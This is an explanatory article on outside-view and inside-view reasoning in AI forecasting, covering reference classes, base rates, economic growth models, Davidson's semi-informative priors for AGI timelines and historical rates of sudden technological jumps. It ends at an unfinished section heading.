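# Outside and inside views in forecasting AI risk

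## What the outside view and the inside view are

The outside view and the inside view are two ways of making a forecast. A forecaster who takes the outside view asks how often an outcome occurred in a class of similar past cases. One who takes the inside view works from the details of the case itself, such as its parts, its causes and the plan for carrying it out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s while studying how people misjudge uncertain quantities. It has since become a point of dispute among people who forecast when powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

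Kahneman came upon the idea while writing a textbook, as he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. He had convinced officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making. His team included teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula who was then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

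He then asked Fox to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and to picture them at the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of them never finished, and that he could think of none among the rest that had needed less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team below average, but not by much. The team argued for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years, the ministry lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

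Fox's own first estimate had been as hopeful as the rest. He knew the history of the other teams but had never connected it with his forecast for this one. Flyvbjerg (2006) stresses in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, a paper on forecasting the cost of large projects, that Fox gave two very different answers to the same problem from the same knowledge. His second answer was an outside view. The earlier teams were its *reference class*, the set of past cases whose outcomes are used to predict a new one, and their 40 percent failure rate was a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome within that class. The team's two-year estimate was an inside view, which they extrapolated from the number of chapters planned and the time the first two had taken.

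Eight years falls within Fox's range, but Kahneman calls that accuracy "surely a fluke" and does not count it as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and here it showed that two years was far too short.

The plan misled people who knew the project well because the first chapters were easier than the later ones, and nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that delayed the work. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, gave the example of a building, which opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. With ten independent hazards of 10 percent each, it is about 65 percent. A planner who imagines the project step by step tends to miss this,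 while one who looks up how long such projects usually take doesn't need to imagine the mishaps, because past completion times already include the delays they caused. Kahneman and Tversky called the error the planning fallacy, and Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the same habit of anchoring on plans and scenarios.

The 1977 paper did not tell forecasters to throw the details away. It separated "singular" information, which concerns the case itself, from "distributional" information about how similar cases turned out, and gave a rule for combining them:

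corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what happened, from 0 when intuition is worthless to 1 when it is perfect. Suppose a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, novels of its type average 4,000, and ρ is about 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. This method still uses the details of the case, but weights them by how well such details have predicted outcomes before.

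Kahneman and Tversky conceded that this rule will rarely predict an outcome beyond any yet observed. They defended it on the grounds that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the rare exceptions will also mistake many ordinary cases for exceptions. They also accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant distribution to consult, such as predicting when someone will find a cure for leukaemia. In such cases the expert has only singular information, unless the question can be recast as one about a wider class. Much of the argument over AI is about whether predicting its arrival is more like predicting the sales of a novel or the date of a cure for leukaemia.

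### What AI forecasts are about

Forecasters of AI mostly argue over three quantities. One is the *timeline*, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level. Forecasters choose different levels. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone, the date by which he gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving, from late 2029 to mid 2028. A median doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his colleague Eli Lifland put his median in mid 2032, with a 10 percent chance that the milestone would come by mid 2027 and another 10 percent that it would not come before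 2085.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the forecast here is of how long it will last. Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the automated coder, and a 60 percent chance that it would arrive less than three years after. The group defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

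The last quantity is the probability of catastrophe, often called P(doom). According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began as an inside joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s and refers to the likelihood that thinking machines will wipe out humanity. The essay compares it with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check Graunt's base rate, but no comparable records exist for civilisations that built superintelligent machines.

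A view on one of these quantities does not determine the others. Fox's answer contained two forecasts, whether a team would finish and when, and neither could be worked out from the other. Lifland started from a single model of AI progress, but his own forecast had a later timeline and a faster takeoff than the model's. He thought the automated coder would probably arrive later than the model predicted, because of undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He expected a faster takeoff after that because AI might also automate the design and production of hardware, which the model left out. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected automated coding a little sooner than Lifland did and AI at the level of top experts a little later.

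The probability of catastrophe also depends on the chance that things go wrong if the technology arrives. Suppose two people both see a 50 percent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution, by 2035. If one thinks such AI has a 4 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and the other thinks 40 percent, AI arriving by 2035 adds 2 percentage points of risk to the first forecast and 20 to the second. The speed of takeoff affects that conditional chance, because a fast takeoff leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. The AI's goals and the competence of the people in charge of it affect it too.

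Forecasts can also differ because of an unstated condition. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the group had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The group now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, rather than what will happen.

### How the terms spread

By 2021, people were using "outside view" to mean much more than reference classes, at least in discussions of AI. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, proposed that people stop using the term. Two years earlier, he had read the research on superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and had urged everyone to use the outside view far more. Since then, he had seen people, himself included, do many different things and call them all using the outside view.

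Some of them did use reference classes. Others extended a trend line, combined several methods intuitively, or adjusted an estimate to correct for a suspected bias. Some deferred to expert surveys, markets or conventional opinion. Some appealed to priors, the probabilities they held before looking at the evidence, even when those came from intuition. Others distrusted a claim because it sounded like science fiction.

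Kokotajlo's list of things that people called the "inside view" was just as mixed, and several of its items seem very similar to items on the first list. Deferring to many people counted as an outside view, for example, while deferring to a few trusted people counted as an inside view. Extending a trend counted as an outside view, but it became an inside view if somebody argued that this was the right trend to extend. A timelines model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appeared on both lists. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when developers will have it. Kokotajlo explained that the label depends on what the model is compared with. Cotra's model looks like an inside view next to a bare extrapolation of economic growth, but like an outside view next to taking the word of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

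Kokotajlo's main complaint was that people can use the term "outside view" to make a claim seem better supported than it is. Psychologists had gathered evidence that reference classes improve forecasts. Someone who calls a thing unlikely "on the outside view" benefits from that evidence, even if the remark is based only on a feeling that the thing is weird. Kokotajlo also objected to a common recipe in which people take some outside views, add an inside view if they feel expert enough, and weight them all by intuition. He argued that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, had not recommended this.

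Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and he compiled the lists from what he called fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations. His argument needs only the premise that some methods on the list have been tested better than others, which is plainly true, so it doesn't depend on the 20 percent figure.

He thought each method was right in some situations, but he wanted people to name the one they were using, such as a reference class, a trend, deference to the markets, or a wild guess. He called a comparison based on few cases or loose similarities an "analogy", and thought it should not be presented as a reference class.

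Two reviewers on LessWrong, where the post appeared, liked it but kept using the words. One called the proposal far too absolute, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody concludes that those concepts are worthless. This reviewer thought it would be enough to pause before saying "outside view" and to ask others what they mean by it. The reviewer had also seen the slogan "taboo the outside view" do harm in conversation. Kokotajlo replied that the milder version was very sensible but that he stood by the stronger one. Other people had told him that the slogan helped, and he suggested that a poll might settle the question.

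The second reviewer defended the broad contrast itself. Most of the moves on the "outside" list look at patterns and the general shape of events, while those on the "inside" list look at mechanisms and make specific claims about how things work. Keeping track of which kind of argument one is hearing is useful, and it need not imply that either kind is better or has science behind it. This seems right, and it leaves Kokotajlo's complaint about credibility standing. "Outside" and "inside" can describe how an argument proceeds. The track record of reference classes belongs only to forecasts that use one. (Kokotajlo himself has not come round. In the 2025 model post he notes that some would call the model "inside-viewy", and that he dislikes the term.)

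### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

People also use "inside view" and "outside view" for the difference between what a person concludes alone and what they believe after hearing that others disagree. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists this among the secondary meanings. Clearer terms are *independent impression*, for what someone would believe without deferring to anyone else, and *all-things-considered view*, for their final belief after allowing for other people's opinions and for errors in their own model. This distinction is separate from the earlier one, since a forecaster can reach an independent impression from reference classes alone.

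In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis gives the example of a claim that he might assign a probability of 0.8 on his own judgement, and 0.6 after accounting for his peers' views. He would act on the 0.6, but the 0.8 is usually more helpful to publish, because other people can then combine it with other estimates themselves. If ten forecasters each publish a figure they have already adjusted towards the other nine, anyone who averages the ten counts the same opinions several times, and the forecasters seem to agree more than their evidence warrants.

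In practice the two are hard to keep apart. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* records that when the idea was new, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that most knowledge is second-hand to some degree. It is unclear, for example, whether a fact someone recently looked up in an encyclopedia is an impression or a belief. The same problem arises in the newest AI forecasts. One input to the AI Futures Project's model is the growth of "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses surveys of Anthropic's staff to derive a doubling time of about three and a half months for the part of the uplift above 1. Kokotajlo entered five months, partly in deference to two researchers who thought growth was slower, so other people's opinions had entered his forecast before the model produced a date. One of his co-authors made an adjustment after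 the model had run, lowering its 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent because he found it too confident.

Even if every forecaster kept these things apart and said exactly which method produced each number, their causal models would still conflict. A *causal model* is an explicit account, usually with equations, of how inputs such as computing power and research produce AI progress or AI risk. The 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, presents a rival model with eight. It also points to a weakness in the larger model. A single parameter, which governs whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from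 2028 to 2049. The midpoint of those dates is 2038, which neither setting predicts. When causal models conflict, a forecaster has to decide whether to choose the best one, average them, or look for the assumption that causes the disagreement.

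## The case for starting from reference classes

When causal models disagree, a forecaster can start by asking how often similar things have happened, and put off choosing among the models. A model of AI progress includes only the causes its builders thought of, but past outcomes also reflect causes nobody thought of, as the finishing times of the earlier curriculum teams did. Those causes can help as well as hinder, so the argument doesn't assume that detailed forecasts always err towards optimism.

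Reference classes also reduce the influence of the forecaster's motives. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs because a city that gives honest figures will lose its grant to one that doesn't. A forecast based on past outcomes corrects for both because it doesn't rely on planners' expectations of their own performance. This protection is also useful in forecasting AI, since many people who make those forecasts also build AI, invest in it or campaign against it.

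The advice is only to start from the reference class. Joseph Matveyenko, a forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, begins with a historical base rate whatever the topic and then adjusts it for current circumstances. Flyvbjerg allows project managers to use a smaller correction than the class implies only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects.

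### Evidence from large projects

Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects show how badly ordinary forecasts can go wrong. After inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. Passenger numbers on new railways averaged about half the forecast. The errors did not scatter around zero or shrink as methods improved, as they should have if the trouble were poor data or crude models. Cost forecasts were no more accurate at the end of the 70 years covered than at the beginning.

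In 2004, the UK Department for Transport adopted a correction for cost estimates that Flyvbjerg had helped design. An analyst chooses a class of completed projects, works out how far their costs overran, and finds where the new project should fall in that distribution. The class for roads had 172 projects, and 80 percent of them overran by 32 percent or less. Suppose a planner estimates that a motorway will cost £100 million. The planner should ask for £132 million if a one-in-five risk of going over budget is acceptable, or £115 million if even odds are acceptable.

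The first recorded use of the method was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the department's figures for rail and found that the budget would have to be £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. So although the promoters had allowed for optimism, their total was too low for even a 50 percent chance. The line was still only a plan when Flyvbjerg wrote, so the case shows how the method works but doesn't test it.

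The project data are strong evidence that inside views go wrong, but weaker evidence that reference classes do better. None of the several hundred forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed used a reference class, so the data allow no direct comparison. For that, Flyvbjerg cites an experiment on new college students, who on average expected to outperform 84 percent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers. Their average rating was 20 percent lower, though still overconfident.

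Forecasting a new technology resembles this work in some ways. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most when an organisation attempts something it has never done before, because optimism is strongest then. But he is thinking of projects like a city's first metro, which other cities have already built. He concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. His road data also come from completed projects, so they show how much a finished road costs but not how likely a project is to be finished, which matters most for a technology nobody has built.

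The direction of the error may not carry over either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed surveys, prediction markets and models, and found that forecasters have mostly moved their dates for advanced AI earlier over the past five years. Builders' underestimates of time and cost might instead suggest that AI will arrive later than people expect. The railway data give a reason to look for a systematic error in AI forecasts, but only the record of those forecasts can show its direction.

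### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's tournaments come closer to a controlled test. Between 2011 and 2015, US intelligence agencies sponsored four yearly contests with 100 to 150 questions each, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared forecasters randomly assigned to take a course in probabilistic reasoning with others who did not take it. The course took less than an hour and taught people to look for comparison classes and base rates, and also to average independent evidence, revise their beliefs in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases.

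The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Training consistently improved scores by 6 to 11 percent, which is a small gain on any one question. For example, someone who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.18, and improving that score by 6 to 11 percent is equivalent to having said 71 or 72 percent. But it is a good result for an hour of training that still had an effect months later.

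We don't know how much of the gain came from base rates. Chang and colleagues left for future work the question of which parts of the course had helped, and on which kinds of question. The best forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments used more comparison classes when they explained their reasoning, but they were also more willing to weigh clashing perspectives, among other differences.

The questions also differed from those about AI. Most concerned kinds of events that had happened before, such as missile tests, and they resolved within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The results should apply best to short-range questions about AI, such as whether a company will release a model by June. They give less support for using a base rate to forecast something that has never happened and may be decades away. There, the case for reference classes depends mostly on the argument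 about unforeseen causes, and a forecaster has to find a class that fits.

### Economic history as a reference class

One candidate is the history of the world economy. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of total world output over two million years. He treated that history as a few long periods, which he called growth modes, each with its own steady rate of growth. In the May 2000 revision, the version he preferred had three modes:

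| Mode | When it became dominant | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

For the period before hunting, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the industrial revolution as a gradual transition that was still under way in 2000, when output was doubling roughly every 15 years.

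Hanson then asked what would happen if another transition of the same kind occurred. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the earlier speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. His other version of the model, which adds four growth curves together, gave a wider range of about 18 days to 4 years.

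Hanson's outside view predicts an upheaval because he counted past upheavals, though people often expect outside views to be cautious and predict more of the same. He brings in computers only after making the forecast, as a plausible cause, since machines that replace most human labour might make such growth possible. He admits that the forecast sounds fantastic, but points out that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as strange beforehand.

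The forecast is more reliable about the speed of the next mode than about its date. When Hanson refitted the preferred model using only data up to 1900, it gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but moved the transition date from 2020 to 2060. His dates for the next mode are even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. The inference also rests on only three transitions, and one of them is between brain size and economic output, which are different quantities. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. He has kept to roughly the same forecast since. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects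 that within a century or so the economy will shift, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster.

Another researcher drew an equally radical forecast from the same kind of data without dividing history into modes. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, started from the observation that the growth rate itself has risen as the economy has grown. In its simplest form, his model is:

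growth rate = s × (size of the economy)^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from figures going back to 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. Because the intervals keep shrinking by this ratio, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Roodman added random shocks to the equation to get a probability distribution for the date when output becomes infinite, rather than a single year, and the median was 2047.

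He does not believe that output will become infinite. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It could speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. The model itself also calls for some caution, because it puts the chance that no explosion ever comes at about 1 in 10^69. No historical record could justify that much confidence, and the figure assumes that the equation will continue to hold.

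In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made an earlier forecast of this type. They fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, and world population was growing at only about 1 percent a year when Roodman wrote. The curve had described the past well, but growth slowed when people began having fewer children.

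Recent growth has not so far supported the radical forecasts. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, found that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend. By Roodman's figures, world output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. That is slower than the 15 years Hanson gave for the late 1990s, and the doubling time shows no sign of falling toward the 6.3 years that his preferred model implied. A forecaster who looks only at the past two centuries will expect roughly steady growth, while one who looks at ten thousand years will expect acceleration, and the data alone are not enough to decide which period is the right class. The longer histories do show that a forecast of drastic change can have precedents too.

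### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Economic history provides little evidence about AI in particular. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked what probability an isolated person should give to artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to pay the human. The person he imagined went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually held to have begun, and has since received only a yearly report on how much effort is going into AI and whether anyone has built AGI yet.

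He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial that might succeed, and after 64 failures it gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year. Over the 16 years to 2036, this adds up to about 20 percent. But the rule also gives a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent within the first ten. Nobody who knows how long ambitious research usually takes would have believed those figures in 1956, and the high starting estimate also raises the later ones.

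Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the starting chance. His method requires a date when serious research began, a unit that counts as one trial, and a first-trial probability f, the chance of success on the first attempt. In its standard form, after n failures:

chance on the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/f)

With no failures the formula gives back f, and each failure then lowers the chance a little. Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is one half. For Davidson's central value, f = 1/300, and 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance for the next year is 1 / (64 + 300), or 1 in 364. To find the chance over 16 years, one multiplies together the chances of failing in each:

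363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

That is about 0.958, which leaves a chance of success of about 4.2 percent.

Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who starts out thinking a project will probably take centuries should not be much discouraged when it is unfinished after a few decades. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not a strong reason to give a very low probability of AGI by 2036. In his framework, anyone who gives a probability much below 5 percent must have started out expecting the work to take hundreds or thousands of years.

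The result depends almost entirely on f, which he estimated using reference classes. He thought the most informative class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and then allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. From this class, he estimated f at about 1/300 on cautious assumptions and 1/50 on optimistic ones. Another class, inventions that transformed work and society, implied an f below 1/130 because such inventions are so rare.

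He also checked that the method would not predict too many breakthroughs elsewhere. If ten transformative technologies are under development and fewer than one is likely to arrive every twenty years, f should be below 1/100. The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had resolved about 1 in 170 per year, but he thought these were the least like AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

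A calendar year is a crude unit, because a year in which thousands of people work on AI offers more chances of success than one in which a few dozen do. As an alternative, Davidson counted each 1 percent increase in the total research effort so far as a trial. He estimated that AI research had been growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research as a whole. If the rate of 1 in 300 suits a field growing at the ordinary pace, each year of AI research counts as about 2.6 ordinary years. The past 64 years then count as about 164 and the next 16 as about 41, so the chance by 2036 is 41 / (300 + 164 + 41), or roughly 8 percent. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, but when f is this small the added chances have the larger effect.

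Counting computation raises the figure further. In this version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036. He also expected spending on the largest training run to rise from the $4.6 million or so that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. That packs a great many trials into 16 years. He also gave half the weight to a late starting date, on the view that failures tell us little if they came before computers were powerful enough to have a chance. These were his estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036:

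| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

To combine them, he gave each version an initial weight of 30 percent and kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given the highest probability of AGI by 2020. His final estimate of the probability of AGI was 8 percent by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18 percent) and 20 percent by 2100 (5 to 35 percent). He acknowledged that the weights were intuitive and encouraged readers to use their own.

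The estimate dates from March 2021, and the years since have exposed the method's main limitation. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar version with f = 1/300 will have counted 70 years of failure, with ten left before 2036, and its probability of AGI by 2036 will have fallen from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. Most other forecasts have moved the opposite way. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before.

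Those forecasters were responding to what AI systems had learned to do, which Davidson had deliberately left out. He listed the omission among his method's weaknesses and noted that some people consider such evidence the most important kind. In 2021 he thought that including it would lower the near-term figures, since the best systems were then far from AGI. That reason has weakened as the systems have improved. He always meant his 8 percent as a prior, and it was useful as one because it showed that even someone with no opinion about the technology should have taken AGI by 2036 seriously.

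### How often technology jumps

Reference classes can also inform forecasts of takeoff speed. One reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI might make a sudden leap instead of improving steadily, and past technologies give some idea of how common such leaps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. It has made 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years.

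*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes ten events that involved large, robust jumps in progress. A jump counted as large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and as robust if it clearly broke with the previous trend. The tallest known structures grew from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, and then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres. The power of explosives relative to their weight rose about fourfold in a thousand years, and then more than two-thousandfold with the first nuclear weapons. The other eight events were an enormous steamship, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a bridge in New York, a German long-range gun, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor.

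The same data give two very different base rates. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years in the average trend, or roughly a 1 percent chance in any decade. But because each jump was so large, they accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend. The first figure is the natural place to start when estimating whether AI will jump in the next ten years, and the second when estimating whether AI will cross a particular level, such as human ability, in a jump or by gradual steps.

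AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in about a third of the trends it studied. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found 12 with big jumps. Its guess is that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, or 4 in 50, and it suggests that even this is probably too many.

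The study's two AI trends were smooth. The ratings of the best chess programs never ran more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that drew many researchers to neural networks, was not more than ten years ahead of its trend either, though that comparison rests on only two years of earlier competition results. Grace remarks that two trends are not very many. Both also end before the large language models that forecasters now argue about.

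Jumps tended to come with lasting changes of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature at which superconductors work jumped in 1987, and progress afterwards was more than ten times as fast as before. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress rather than a return to the old trend.

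Some of the jumps would have surprised only people who were watching the wrong trend. Early aeroplanes were no faster than ocean liners and could not cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved year by year, and by the time they could fly the distance, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Intercontinental missiles were similar. A rocket must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first to do it was bound to break the speed record for the crossing by a wide margin. As Grace points out, anyone following the speed of rockets could have seen that jump coming, although they would not have predicted it from the history of ships and aircraft.

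## Whether AI has a usable reference class

The first non-stop Atlantic flight looks like a leap compared with the history of ships, but like steady progress compared with the history of aeroplanes. A single event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the frequencies alone don't show which class to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The English logician John Venn illustrated it in the 19th century with invented statistics. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so one class gives him a 90 percent chance of harm and the other a 90 percent chance of benefit.

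The natural response is to use figures on English people with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher of science, recommended roughly this, using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But each narrowing leaves fewer cases, and a class that matched Smith in every respect, including his age, job and medical history, would contain only him. Anyone who uses a broader class has to judge which of his traits matter in Madeira. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that most people who don't define probability as a frequency also face this problem. In his view, the chance that Smith comes to harm has no definite value until somebody specifies what to take as given, such as that he is English.

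An insurer with thousands of patients can partly avoid the reference class problem. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of human-level AI is an individual case, and the narrowest class that contains it has no past cases.

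### The classes people have proposed

Forecasters have therefore used wider classes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson defended his comparison with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. A LessWrong contributor writing as taw grouped the idea of runaway machine intelligence with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, taw said, had ever come true.

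Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expected a self-improving machine to overtake humanity abruptly, answered both of them in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He wrote that if he had to pick a class, it would be great changes in what produces complex designs, which also includes the origin of life and the point at which human designers joined evolution. Those cases suggest that anyone who expects business as usual will look absurdly conservative. He called the exchange "reference class tennis" and did not want to take part in it.

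Two other comparisons are common. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Sceptics of AI hype point to the field's earlier booms, which ended in slumps called AI winters.

| Reference class | Who proposes it | Past cases | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor | 3: electricity, computers, the internet | Economic effects that take decades |
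| Transitions to faster growth | Hanson | 3 speed-ups between 4 periods | An economy that doubles in weeks or months |
| Waves of enthusiasm about AI | Sceptics of AI hype | 2, ending in the 1970s and the late 1980s | Disappointing results and a loss of funding |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | taw | Many, but nobody has counted them | No new world |
| Displacement by a more intelligent species | Russell | 1 usual example: humans and other apes | People lose control of their future |
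| Changes in what produces complex designs | Yudkowsky | 2: the origin of life, human design | An abrupt and enormous break |

Counts this small would support only loose conclusions even if AI clearly belonged to the class. Suppose all three past cases had the same outcome. If the true rate of that outcome were only 37 percent, three out of three would still happen about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Wider classes have more cases but are less relevant. Counting every newcomer that ever competed with an established species would expand the class of displaced species to thousands of cases, but few of those newcomers won by being more intelligent, and greater intelligence is the reason for comparing them with AI.

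Some of the classes also select their members by outcome. Hanson's consists of the occasions when growth sped up enormously. It leaves out electricity and computers because growth did not jump nearly as much when they arrived. The class can therefore suggest how large a jump AI would cause if it caused one, but not how likely such a jump is. A list of failed prophecies has the same flaw, since every entry failed by definition. Taw's wording avoids this, because one can recognise a belief in a coming new world before knowing whether it will come true. But the list must then include anyone around 1800 who expected steam power to remake society, and that belief came true. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

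The classes also don't all help answer the same question. Sarma and colleagues separate what AI can do from how widely organisations deploy it and how far society changes as a result. In the survey where AI researchers predicted that machines would be better than humans at every task in 2047, they predicted the full automation of labour in 2116. The slow spread of electricity could be a good guide to the gap between those dates without helping to predict the earlier one.

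### AI as normal technology

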